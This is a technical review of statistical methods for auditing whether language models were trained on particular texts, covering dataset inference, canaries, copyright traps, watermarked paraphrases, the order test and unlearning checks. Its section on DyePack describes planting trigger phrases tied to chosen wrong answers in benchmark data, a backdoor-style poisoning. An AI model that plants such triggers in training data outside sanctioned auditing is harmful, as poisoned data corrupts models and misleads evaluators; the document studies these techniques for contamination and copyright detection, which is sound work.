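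A random split shouldn't fail like this. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the posts' different topics, which give the two groups different words. The likely statistical reason is that posts were assigned at random, but the test treated each passage as independent. If passages from the same post also end up in both the fitting half and the testing half, the linear model can learn a quirk of that post and use it again in testing. Keeping each post's passages together in every split and shuffle would show whether this accounts for the whole failure.

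The first row also shows why a blind classifier can fail as a safety check, because an AUC of 0.520 is hard to tell from guessing on a small test set. Suppose an auditor with 1,000 texts per set trains a classifier on 800 from each and tests it on the remaining 200. The measured AUC then has a standard error of about 0.03. If the classifier picks up only a mismatch of 0.1 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.528, the check will miss it about three times in four. With the same mismatch, a pooled test on the full 1,000 would give a false positive for an innocent developer 72% of the time.

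Zhao and colleagues point out that a dishonest claimant could exploit this weakness by supplying comparison texts that differ from the suspect ones. The novelist could hand over rough early drafts, for instance. Most language models would predict these less accurately than the polished books, and an arbiter who can't see the training data would have trouble telling the resulting p-value from one that reflects a real detection.

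### Generating the comparison set

Their repair is to have a language model write the comparison texts, so that neither side gets to choose them. Asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the suspect texts didn't work. A classifier could identify the paraphrases with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". A more elaborate procedure brought this down to 0.52:

1. Cut the suspect texts into snippets of at most 64 tokens and shuffle them.
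2. Fine-tune a generator, in this case Llama 3 8B, on some of the snippets.
3. Give the generator the first half of each remaining snippet and let it write the second half.
4. Use the real second halves as the suspect set and the generated ones as the comparison set.

Each real ending is paired with a generated ending that follows the same opening. Even an AUC of 0.52 is enough to cause false accusations. Ordinary dataset inference on these pairs gave p-values below 0.001 whether or not the model had trained on the texts.

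Zhao and colleagues therefore train two classifiers to recognise generated endings. One uses only the text, while the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If T and C are the probabilities that the text-only and combined classifiers give to "generated", the test computes for each pair

[C(generated) − C(real)] − [T(generated) − T(real)]

and asks whether the average is above zero. The text-only classifier measures the difference between human and machine writing, so any further advantage for the combined one should come from training. They also force the weights on the membership scores to be positive. Generated text tends to be simpler and to have a lower loss, and an unconstrained fit could reverse a score's meaning to exploit that.

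On the blogger's posts, the p-value was 0.01 for the training group and 0.13 for the non-members, so the test no longer falsely identified the non-members as training data. On 16 subsets of the Pile, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and a threshold of 0.05, every verdict was correct.

Some of the p-values for member and non-member data were close, though. Zhao and colleagues state that all the non-member p-values were above 0.1, but their table gives 0.06 for StackExchange, 0.07 for GitHub and for European Parliament proceedings, and 0.09 for US court opinions. The p-value for Wikipedia articles used in training was 0.04. A threshold of 0.1 would have produced four false positives out of 16. At a threshold of 0.001, the test would have detected only nine of the 16 subsets used in training.

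Those four low values may have arisen because a large model's loss on a passage carries information about how natural the passage is, which a two-layer classifier can't extract from the text alone. Membership scores could therefore help to detect generated text even if the model had never trained on the real endings. In all four subsets, the combined classifier did outperform the text-only one on non-members, by 1.5 to 2.5 points of AUC. Giving the text-only classifier the loss from a second model that had not trained on the suspect texts would help to separate this effect from the effect of training.

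### Comparing texts with their own paraphrases

The self-comparison method avoids the need for a matched set by comparing each text with a paraphrased version of itself. It takes passages of up to 150 tokens, keeps the first half and has another model, Gemma 2, paraphrase the second. It then computes the suspect model's loss on the original and paraphrased second halves. If the model trained on the passage, the familiar opening should make the original wording more probable, so the paraphrase should raise the loss sharply. Paraphrasing the whole passage had a much weaker effect, presumably because it removed the opening too.

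Paraphrasing also raises the loss on unseen text, so the method still needs some known non-members, but they can come from any source. The auditor computes the p-value of the change in loss after paraphrasing for both the suspect set and the known non-members, at increasing sample sizes. The auditor concludes that the model was trained on the suspect set if that set's log p-value ends at least 10 lower than the non-members' and also falls faster by a fixed margin.

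On five public language models, self-comparison detected 97% of the collections used in training, and over 99% of the collections it flagged had been used. Dataset inference, given the same unmatched non-members, flagged every collection as training data. On GPT-4o, self-comparison detected 94% of the sets drawn from the Bible, *Pride and Prejudice*, Harry Potter and other books that OpenAI's models probably trained on, with no false positives.

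These figures rest on fewer sources than they seem to. For the public language models, the unseen collections were 100 samples of 500 texts, all drawn from either recent web pages or *New Yorker* caption-contest entries. If paraphrasing has a mild effect on one of those sources, all 100 samples will be classified as unseen together. The method also replaces one assumption with another, that paraphrasing damages unseen text from different sources about equally. A novelist's prose may lose more than a news report does when Gemma rewrites it, and the method would then wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the novelist's work. Running the method on the Pile's validation texts, as in the WikiMIA swap, would be a harder and more informative check. And because the method uses fixed margins instead of a significance level, the auditor can't state a false-positive rate for its results.

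### A correction noisier than the test

*Excess Separability*, from August 2026, makes exchangeability a condition for running a test at all. Its requirement is that, if the model is clean, someone given only the text of an item could do no better than chance at saying which set it came from. Three kinds of comparison set can meet this:

- **Random injection.** Someone who controls training divides a pool of items at random and trains on one half. This is the only exact method.
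- **A commissioned twin.** Writers produce new items to match the old ones. GSM1k, for example, contains 1,000 arithmetic problems written to match the GSM8K benchmark on difficulty for humans, number of steps and size of answers. The match is only as good as the list of features.
- **A split within one corpus.** The Pile's training and validation sets are an example, though some of its subsets drift over time and need checking.

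Sets divided by date or taken from different sources fail the requirement. Most existing benchmarks have no comparison set that meets it, and *Excess Separability* recommends that benchmark creators hold back a random fraction of the items at release.

The study also tries to correct for any remaining difference. It trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell suspect items from comparison items using the model's internal activations at each layer. The obvious statistic is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of a control classifier that has no access to those activations. In simulations with no contamination, this statistic's false-positive rate ranged from 3% to 99%, depending on how many features the control classifier had. This problem could also affect any other method that measures an advantage over a text-only classifier, including the one for generated endings.

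*Excess Separability* instead looks at how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer:

T = sum over layers of w × (probe accuracy − placebo accuracy)

The weights w add up to zero, so anything that raises accuracy equally at every layer cancels out. The placebo accuracy comes from a probe trained to separate two groups of known non-members, chosen to differ in their surface features about as much as the suspect and comparison items do. It estimates the accuracy that differences in text alone would produce at each layer. In one simulation, the false positive rate was 72% without this correction and 5% with it.

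In audits of real models, the exchangeability check worked as intended. A classifier without access to the audited model separated WikiMIA's two groups with about 86% accuracy, so the protocol gave no verdict. On two sources from the Pile, the classifier's accuracy was between 49% and 52%, and all four audits there found no contamination.

The hardest trial used models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated with a random subset of PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. Because the subset was random, the questions left out formed an exactly exchangeable comparison set. One of four audits gave a p-value of 0.0075 for questions the model had trained on seven times. But with 50 copies of the same questions, the p-value was 0.21, even though more repetition should have strengthened the signal.

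The correction caused the problem because its value depends on which non-members go into the two placebo groups, but the original p-value was calculated as if the correction were exact. Across eight random choices of groups, the correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution, which is the spread of T that chance alone would produce. If the null's standard deviation is 1, the combined standard deviation for the seven-copy audit is √(1 + 1.31²), or 1.65, so a result 2.4 null standard deviations from zero is less than 1.5 combined standard deviations away. Including this extra variation raised the p-value to 0.0745. The problem did not appear in the simulations because they grouped the placebo items by a close stand-in for the feature that caused the surface differences. On real text, an auditor has to guess which feature matters.

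## Whether a test can prove training, and designs with a known error rate

A well-matched comparison set lowers the risk of a false accusation, but the auditor usually can't say by how much. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can determine this for ordinary published text, and that these tests therefore can't prove to a judge that a model was trained on it.

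### The argument against proof

Their argument runs as follows:

1. An accuser has to show that the test rarely accuses innocent developers. This requires a known limit on its false-positive rate.
2. For a text x, that rate is the share of models trained without x that the test would flag anyway.
3. Measuring this share would mean training the developer's model again, many times, without x. Outsiders know neither the data nor the full training procedure, and a frontier model costs too much to retrain.
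4. Accusers therefore try the test on other texts, using the one model that exists. The error rate they get describes those texts under that model, which is a different quantity.

Step 2 depends on what "trained without x" means, since the phrase could cover almost any training data, including data full of near-copies of x. Zhang and colleagues define it with an imaginary coin. The developer gathers its data D, which includes x, and tosses the coin to decide whether to delete x before training. The null hypothesis is that it deleted x and left everything else in place, including any reviews and quotations of x. The false-positive rate is then

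P(the test flags x, given a model trained on D without x)

where the probability covers everything that chance decides during training. LiRA's OUT models are samples of this kind, but only a researcher who can imitate the developer's training can make them.

The substitute in step 4 can give a false positive rate far from the true one. Suppose a model trained without x ends up with a loss on x of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and a loss of 1 on every other unseen text. An auditor who flags losses below 0.5 would find no false positives among a million other unseen texts, even though the true false positive rate for x is 50%. Real models are less extreme, but Hayes and colleagues found that many verdicts on single texts change when the training run uses a different random seed.

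The example works only because x differs from the comparison texts in a way the auditor can't see. If someone had drawn x at random from a large pool and used the rest as the comparison set, they would rarely have drawn such an unusual text. Dataset inference seems to provide such a random draw when an author compares a published book with its unpublished drafts.

Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that the book could equally well have been about Leo Osborne. This is a more favourable case for the method than any real author could provide. A developer then deletes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its data and trains a model on the rest. The model will still assign a higher probability to the Harry version than to the Leo version, because encyclopaedia articles, reviews and fan pages are full of Harry Potter. The two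 versions were exchangeable when Rowling chose between them, but not after the book was published and people began writing about it. A fair comparison would need a model trained on the internet as it would be if everyone had spent decades writing about Leo Osborne instead.

How much this matters depends on what the auditor is looking for. If people discuss a benchmark's published questions on forums and the model learns from those discussions, the benchmark score is suspect whether or not the developer had the original file. For the novelist, a positive result caused by reviews would lead to a false accusation that the developer trained on the book.

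The argument also holds when x is a whole collection of texts, which Zhang and colleagues allow. Pooling texts averages out random errors that affect each one separately. But publication makes all the published texts more familiar at once, so a larger sample magnifies its effect, as it would for any other mismatch between the sets.

### Evidence short of proof

Pratyush Maini, the lead author of both the original dataset inference paper and its extension to language models, has since co-written work that accepts much of this criticism. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) agree that error rates estimated from non-members gathered afterwards are unsound, and instead compare a published text with private paraphrases of it. Reviews and fan pages repeat a book's content, which all the versions share, so they should affect the results for every version alike. This would solve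 the Harry Potter problem but not the problem of quotation, which spreads only the published wording.

The comparison texts that Zhao and colleagues generated have the same weakness. A model trained on quotations from the real text would assign higher probability to the real endings than to the generated ones, and the correction for machine-written style would not remove that difference.

One could also reply that proof is too high a standard. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* likens retraining a model with and without a text to a randomised trial, and testing a finished model to an observational study.

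In that 2026 paper's terms, the observational study suffers from confounding, because the members and non-members differ in other ways, and from interference, because training on one text can change the model's response to another. Doctors used observational studies to establish that smoking causes cancer, but they needed many studies with different weaknesses. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the assumptions a single audit needs: that there is a suitable population of known non-members, that they are exchangeable with the candidates under stated conditions, and that the scoring rule is fixed before calibration. It proposes using the identified documents as statistical support and as leads in a copyright dispute.

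According to *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025), courts can already infer copying from outputs that closely resemble a work, together with signs that the developer had access to it. Membership inference is one possible source of such signs. The paper also suggests moving the burden of proof to the developer, who has the data. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that because a judge can't see the original corpus, useful evidence has to hold up even if the developer disguised the data, for instance by paraphrasing it before training. Current scores respond mostly to wording and to differences between the sets being compared.

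A judge applying a weaker standard of proof still needs to know the test's error rate. Suppose a test detects training 80% of the time. With a false-positive rate of 5%, a positive result multiplies the odds of training by 16, which would raise a judge's estimate of the probability of training from 50% to 94%. If a hidden mismatch has raised the false-positive rate to 40%, the same result only doubles the odds, and the estimate should rise only to 67%. That may still justify ordering the developer to disclose its data, which would settle the matter directly.

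### Drawing the text at random

Zhang and colleagues' way out is to stop asking how the model might have turned out and ask how the text might have turned out. Before release, the owner draws x at random from a set of N candidates. Once the model exists, the auditor sorts all N by a membership score, most member-like first, and reports training if x is among the top k. If the draw had no influence on the training data or the training, then

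false-positive rate ≤ k / N

Suppose the developer did not train on x, and take any model that the training might have produced. That model ranks the N candidates in a fixed order. The draw did not affect the model, so x is equally likely to be any of the candidates. At most k candidates can be in the top k places, so the chance that x is one of them is at most k/N. This bound holds for every possible model, so it also holds on average over all of them.

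This design requires no retraining, and the auditor can use any score, however crude. A model that gives one candidate an unusual score without having trained on it leads to a false accusation only if the owner happened to draw that candidate.

Suppose a news site hides a random nine-digit number in an article. There are a billion possible numbers, so to keep the false-positive rate at 1%, an auditor should conclude that the model was trained on the article only if the real number has one of the 10 million lowest losses. If it has the lowest loss of all, the p-value is one in a billion. Instead of computing a billion losses, the auditor can draw 9,999 other numbers at random. If r of them have a loss no higher than the real number's, the p-value is (1 + r) / 10,000, so if r is 41, the p-value is 0.0042.

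A test with a low error rate can still miss training, because a number seen once will barely change a model. The site can pool the evidence by putting a separate number in every article. For an innocent developer, the real number's position, as a fraction of the list, averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.29. If training gives the score an AUC of 0.55, the average position falls to 0.45. Over 100 articles this shift is 1.7 standard errors, and over 1,000 it is 5.5, for a p-value of about 2 in 100 million. The articles can all be on the same subject by the same reporter, because the site draws the numbers independently. The correlation that weakens tests on passages from one novel therefore can't cause a false accusation here.

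### Canaries and copyright traps

Security researchers call a planted random string a canary. It should be meaningless as well as random, so that nobody quotes it and publishing it has no side effects. Web publishers can hide one from readers in a page's code, where crawlers will still find it.

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, added one random string to many documents and compared the model's loss on it with the loss on fresh random strings. In models trained on 100 million tokens, adding the string to more documents strengthened the signal up to about 200 documents, but had little effect beyond that. Longer strings also strengthened the signal, because an average over more characters varies less. More training data weakened the signal in a model with 70 million parameters but hardly changed it in one with 410 million.

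They also tried replacing letters with Unicode characters that look the same to a reader but change the tokens. When Rastogi and colleagues tested this on the TriviaQA benchmark, a set of general-knowledge questions, Mistral 7B's score fell from 67% to 46%.

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to catch copyists, and Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, did something similar with books. They planted one trap in each of 7,500 public-domain books and had the books included in the training data of CroissantLLM. In most of the books the trap was a machine-written passage, and in the others it was an excerpt from the book itself. Training went over the books twice. For the machine-written traps, the best score had these AUCs:

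| Length of trap | Planted 10 times | Planted 100 times | Planted 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Planting a 100-token trap 1,000 times adds 100,000 tokens, which roughly doubles the length of an average book in the collection (98,000 tokens). Even then, if the scores are normally distributed, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would catch only about 8% of the trapped books. Pooling ten books with different traps would raise the power to about 75%. This much repetition is impractical in a printed novel, but a website could hide the traps from readers. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a common web crawler collects text from an invisible part of a page.

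Developers who remove repeated passages would also remove the traps. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) tries to avoid this by planting slightly different versions of a trap instead of exact copies.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the original traps had no bound on the false-positive rate. An owner can add a bound by generating 1,000 traps with the same procedure and publishing one at random.

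### Random strings that documents already contain

Planting can't help with text that is already public, but some documents already contain random-looking strings, such as hashes (fixed-length codes that software computes from a file). Wei and colleagues looked for hashes from the programming site StackExchange in BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times in the training data. One 128-character hash that occurred only 12 times stood out by 10 standard deviations. Two others occurred often but gave only a weak signal, apparently because all the repeats were in one document.

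Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) built a set-level test on this idea in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*. They object to planted canaries because data owners must insert them in advance, crawlers could start skipping them, and nobody can add them to the training data of a model that is already trained. Their test collects hashes, shortened web addresses and similar strings from the suspect set, then generates 127 new strings in the same format for each. A classifier combines several membership scores, and the auditor uses the result to rank each real string among the 128. If the developer did not train on the suspect set, every rank is equally likely, so the test checks whether the observed ranks deviate from a uniform distribution.

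With 100 real strings per set, every set that Pythia or OLMo had trained on gave a p-value of 0.0031 or less. Sets they had not trained on gave values from 0.066 to 0.96.

The result for StackExchange and the largest Pythia model is puzzling because the combined test gave a p-value of 0.0001, yet the AUCs of the six separate scores were all between 0.500 and 0.508. A simple shift in the ranks would need an AUC of about 0.61 to produce that p-value. The classifier may have found a pattern that no single score shows, or the generated strings may have differed slightly from the real ones. A test on unused StackExchange strings would help to decide between these explanations, but Rossi and colleagues' main results cover unused strings from GitHub and from the Pile as a whole, not from StackExchange alone. They did find that generating strings with the wrong letter case causes false positives.

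A natural string can also appear in more than one place. The checksum of a popular download may be on hundreds of sites, so a positive result shows only that the checksum was somewhere in the training data. The auditor should search the web for each string before relying on it.

Rossi and colleagues extend the method to arithmetic problems by swapping the numbers for new ones. After they fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 100 problems, the p-value was below 0.00001. But the people who wrote the original problems probably didn't choose the numbers at random, so the rank lemma gives no guarantee here. Novels usually contain no hashes, so the original method mainly suits code and technical forums.

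### Rewording with a secret key

Rastogi and colleagues hide the random choice in the wording itself. A language model rewrites each text several times, using a different secret key each time. At every step, the key divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and the rewriting model favours green words. This watermark gives each version its own slight bias in vocabulary, which readers don't notice. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. After the audited model's release, the auditor subtracts the private versions' average perplexity (a measure that rises with the loss) from the published version's, and uses a t-test to check whether the average difference is below zero.

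In their main experiment, they continued training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens that included one copy of each of four benchmarks. The p-values ranged from 0.0000066 to 0.0007. Dataset inference, with the private versions as its comparison set, detected none of the four. Rewording without watermarks also worked, but the p-values were at least ten times as large.

The t-test treats each question as separate evidence, which is exactly right only if the public version is chosen at random separately for each question. Rastogi and colleagues instead drew one version for each whole benchmark, so a model that favoured the public key's green words would tend to favour the public version on many questions at once. With five private versions, a strict rank test based on that single draw can't give a p-value below 1/6. Their checks suggest that the bias is small, since 12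 tests on text the model had not seen gave no p-value below 0.07. An owner can avoid the problem by drawing the public version separately for each text.

Benchmarks still work well after rewriting, and the ranking of five models stayed the same on all four. Authors may be less willing to accept the rewritten text. Researchers who reviewed 40 rewritten abstracts of their own papers wanted changes to 12, and novelists would presumably want changes more often.

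Training on enough watermarked text can also make a model favor green tokens in its own output. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detects this when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. For OLMo 2 that would be about 200 billion tokens, so this test is more useful to a company checking whether someone fine-tuned a model on its data than to a single author.

### Benchmarks with planted answers

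An auditor who sees only a model's answers can't compute its loss, but can check whether the model gives a particular wrong answer. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this check to protect benchmarks.

1. Before release, the benchmark's creators choose B trigger phrases, such as an odd remark at the end of a question.
2. For each phrase they draw one of the K answer options at random, and add questions that contain the phrase and give that option as the correct answer.
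3. When a new model comes out, they find its most common answer to the questions with each phrase.
4. They count how many of these match the answers they drew.

A clean model's most common answer to each phrase has nothing to do with the draw, so it matches with probability 1/K. This is the rank lemma with K candidates and k = 1, repeated B times. The number of matches follows a binomial distribution:

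P(at least t matches) = sum over i from t to B of C(B, i) × (1/K)ⁱ × (1 − 1/K)ᴮ⁻ⁱ

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of B. With eight phrases and ten options, seven or more matches have a probability of 8 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.9 + 10⁻⁸, or 0.00000073.

Cheng and colleagues trained five open models for one pass on part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, after turning a tenth of its questions into planted ones. After training, four of the models matched all eight phrases and the fifth matched seven. No clean model matched more than one. A single phrase would not have been enough to show training, because two of the five clean models matched it by chance.

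The guarantee limits only false accusations. The test could still miss a model trained on the benchmark if the developer filtered out the planted questions or trained on the questions without the answers. The experiments also used models fine-tuned directly on the benchmark, which leaves a far stronger trace than a copy among trillions of tokens of web text. The benchmark's creators have to keep the list of planted questions secret while excluding those questions from every model's score.

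### Testing the order of a benchmark

The order of the questions may be random even in a benchmark that nobody prepared for an audit. If its creators shuffled the questions before publishing the file, every order was equally likely. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model distinguishes the published order from other orders. A model that trained on the file may do so because it learned which question follows which, but a model that never saw the file has no basis for doing so.

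The basic version goes like this:

1. Join the questions in their published order and compute the log-probability of the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions and compute it again, m times.
3. Count the number r of shuffled orders that are at least as probable as the published one.
4. Take (1 + r) / (m + 1) as the p-value.

Here the candidates in the rank lemma are the possible orders of the questions. This also deals with most effects of publication, because people may discuss the questions widely online but rarely repeat them in the file's order.

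The smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so a result of one in a hundred billion would take a hundred billion shuffles. The published order also has to beat nearly every shuffled one, though a model may find some orders more probable for reasons of its own, such as two similar questions landing side by side. Oren and colleagues therefore cut the file into consecutive pieces, called shards, and compute for each one

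s = log-probability of the published order − average log-probability of shuffled orders

where the shuffling takes place within the shard. A t-test then checks whether the average of s is above zero. With 1,000 questions in 50 shards, each shard has 20 questions. If s averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 2, the t-value is 0.8 / (2 / √50), or 2.8, and the p-value is about 0.003. About 25 shuffles per shard are enough. In exchange, the guarantee becomes approximate, since a t-test is exact only for bell curves.

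To measure the test's power, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, with benchmarks of about 500 to 1,500 questions mixed in:

| Copies in the training data | p-values from the sharded test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower |
| 50 or 100 | Too small for the software to represent |

In further runs, the test began to catch some benchmarks at two copies, and the threshold for detection was around four.

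Oren and colleagues then audited four open models on seven benchmarks and found one low p-value, 0.001 for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions. In 28 tests of clean models, at least one p-value that low would occur about 3% of the time, and they treat the Mistral result as borderline. As a control, they ran the same tests on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical text, and found no low p-values.

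The control matters because many files are not in random order. MMLU, a collection of exam questions, has 57 separate files, and Oren and colleagues set aside 14 because the test flagged them even for models that could not have seen them. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to benchmarks in many languages, with a threshold of 0.001, and reported contamination in every model it checked except the base version of Gemma. One of those benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If the file keeps them together, even a model that was not trained on XQuAD could assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. The result for base Gemma is some evidence against this explanation, but a control like BioMedLM would be a better check.

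The order test misses any leak that doesn't preserve the file's original order. It can't detect paraphrased questions, a handful of questions copied to a forum, or a file that the developer split up and shuffled before training. Rastogi and colleagues add that it works only if long stretches of the file appear in training within the span of text that a model processes at once. The test also can't help the novelist, because a novel's chapters come in a meaningful order.

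### Singling out one document

A positive result can be no more specific than the unit that was randomized. If a publisher puts the same random string in 200 articles, the string can show that a model was trained on text from the collection, but not which articles it was trained on. A different random string in each article could identify individual articles, if the model learned the string well enough.

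| Design | What chance decides | What a positive result identifies | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different canary or trap in each document | The planted string | One document | Token probabilities |
| Same canary in many documents | The planted string | The collection | Token probabilities |
| Natural strings | The string's characters | A set; one document if its string is unique and well learned | Token probabilities |
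| Watermarked rewording | Which version is public | A set; about 600 questions in practice | Token probabilities |
| Planted answers | The wrong answers | The benchmark | Answers only |
| Order test | The order of the questions | The benchmark file | Token probabilities |

Canaries unique to each document also help when members are rare. If 1% of candidates are members, the auditor needs a power almost 900 times the false-positive rate. With nine-digit numbers, an auditor who accuses only when the real number ranks in the top 1,000 has a false-positive rate of one in a million. A power of 0.09% would then be enough. A publisher could test 100,000 articles this way and expect 0.1 false accusations in total. But most of the articles the developer used would go undetected, unless their numbers appeared many times in the training data.

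## Subset dependence and checks on unlearning

A developer may admit that it trained on a set of texts but claim that it has since removed their influence. Machine unlearning is the attempt to do this without retraining the model from scratch. The biology auditor could encounter this claim if the developer found hazardous papers in its data only after training.

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) divides unlearning methods into exact and inexact ones. Exact methods guarantee removal. For example, a developer can split the data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers, so that deleting an item means retraining only the model that saw it. Inexact methods adjust the finished model, usually with a little more training, and most come with no guarantee. Ideally, the adjusted model behaves as if the developer had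 retrained it without the deleted items. But retraining a large model to check this would defeat the purpose of unlearning, which is to avoid the expense of retraining. By one estimate, GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train.

Researchers typically test unlearning by removing a random 5% to 20% of the training data and checking whether that set as a whole still leaves a trace in the model. There is also reason to look inside the model, because *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) found that changing only the final layer was enough to pass checks based on outputs, even though the earlier layers kept all their information.

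### Split-half Dependence Evaluation

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, propose a set-level test that uses a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce in response to an input. They expect activations on training items to be statistically related, because every training item shifts the same parameters. Activations on unseen items should be closer to independent, because those items did not affect the parameters.

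To measure the relation they use the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC:

HSIC = Tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

HSIC takes two lists of n items each. K is a table of the similarities between each pair of items in the first list, and L is the same for the second. Similarity is exp(−distance² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical activations and falls toward 0 as the distance grows, at a rate set by σ. H is the matrix I − 11ᵀ/n, which subtracts the row and column averages from a table, and Tr sums the diagonal entries. HSIC is high when large entries fall in the same places in both tables.

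*A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* (Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2007) applied HSIC to paragraphs from the Canadian parliament and their French translations. English paragraphs about similar things have similar translations, so the two tables of similarities match. Shuffling the French paragraphs breaks the pairs and shows how high HSIC gets by chance. With 50 pairs and a similarity measure based on strings of letters, the test never missed the link between paragraphs and their translations, and it wrongly found a link between mismatched paragraphs about 5% of the time.

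Split-half Dependence Evaluation, or SDE, applies HSIC to a single set:

1. Divide the suspect set at random into two halves of n items.
2. Run the model on every item and record the activations of one layer, usually the last or the one before it.
3. Shuffle the second half and compute HSIC between the halves. Do this 200 times.
4. Repeat the procedure on the same model with a reference set known to be in the training data and another known to be outside it.
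5. Compare the suspect set's 200 values with those of each reference set, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The suspect set counts as trained or untrained according to which reference is nearer.

### Results on image models

Zhang and colleagues first tried SDE on image classifiers that they had retrained without the forgotten images, so that they knew the right answers. They report F1, which combines the share of "trained" verdicts that are right with the share of trained sets that the test finds. These are the scores when the forgotten images made up 10% of the training data:

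| Images and classifier | 400 images per set | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), AllCNN | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| House numbers (SVHN), ResNet-18 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

With equal numbers of trained and untrained sets, labeling every set as trained would give an F1 of 0.67, so several of the lower scores mean little. The scores for large sets also rest on less evidence than they seem to, because the sets overlap. When the forgotten images were 5% of CIFAR-10's training data, there were at most 2,500 of them, so any two sets of 2,000 shared at least 1,500.

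SDE's advantage over simpler measures was largest when sets were small. One simpler measure is Wasserstein distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, using it to compare the activations with the reference sets gave an F1 of 0.52 for 400 images, while SDE scored 0.88. At 2,000 images, the two methods scored about the same.

They then applied SDE to four inexact unlearning methods, again removing 10% of CIFAR-10 and testing sets of 1,000 forgotten images:

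| Method | Accuracy on forgotten images | Success of a simple membership attack | Forgotten sets that SDE calls untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 93.3% | 0.30 | 87% |
| Random labels | 98.6% | 0.29 | 84% |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 0.29 | 52% |
| Sparsity | 90.6% | 0.42 | 51% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 0.30 | 3% |

The membership attack, which uses the model's confidence in one image at a time, doesn't distinguish Unroll from full retraining, but SDE separates them sharply. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Unroll would have passed existing measures, but accuracy on the forgotten images already showed a problem. A model that had never seen those images got 93.3% of them right, while the Unroll model got 99.2%.

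The same comparison casts doubt on one of SDE's favourable results. The random-labels method trains the model further on the images to be forgotten, but with wrong labels. SDE classified 84% of the sets as untrained afterwards, yet the model was still over five points more accurate on those images than the retrained model, which suggests that it kept much of what it had learned.

Accuracy on forgotten images is a little unstable. In *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, Shen and Li (2026) recomputed the running averages that some layers use to rescale activations in 221 released image models, leaving the trained weights unchanged. This accuracy moved by more than 1.2 points in 47 of the models. The median shift among those 47 was 2.2 points, so this instability probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

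The row for full retraining also shows SDE's false positive rate. SDE classified 13% of the forgotten sets as trained on, though the model had never seen them, so a checker who tested one set would wrongly accuse an honest developer about one time in eight. The rate varied considerably among the five retrained models. It was 6% when SDE used the layer before the last, and below 1% when 20% of the data had been removed. The checker cannot choose the rate in advance, because SDE picks the nearer reference and has no significance level.

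### What the shuffled values measure

SDE detects a real effect in these experiments, because the images to forget were chosen at random. But its published algorithm doesn't measure dependence between the two halves. The argument for this, which is not in the paper, starts with how the halves are paired.

A French paragraph belongs to one particular English paragraph. In SDE, the seventh image of one half has no connection with the seventh image of the other, and the algorithm shuffles the second half before every calculation and keeps only the shuffled values. Averaged over all possible shuffles, HSIC is

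Tr(HKH) × Tr(HLH) / (n − 1)³

To see why, note that shuffling moves every entry of the centred second table around at random. On average, all its diagonal entries become equal and so do all its other entries, which leaves only the total of the diagonal. Each factor in the formula therefore depends on one half alone. With the similarity measure used here, the formula becomes

(1 − k₁) × (1 − k₂) / (n − 1)

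where k₁ and k₂ are the average similarities between two different items within each half. This is a measure of how spread out the activations are. If the average similarity is 0.60 in both halves of a trained set of 1,000 images and 0.65 in both halves of an untrained one, the average values are 0.00032 and 0.00025, with no link between the halves in either case.

Gretton and colleagues derived essentially the same result for large samples. When two variables are independent, the expected HSIC is the spread of one times the spread of the other, divided by the sample size. They use HSIC values from shuffled data as the baseline for no dependence, but in SDE the same kind of values count as evidence of dependence.

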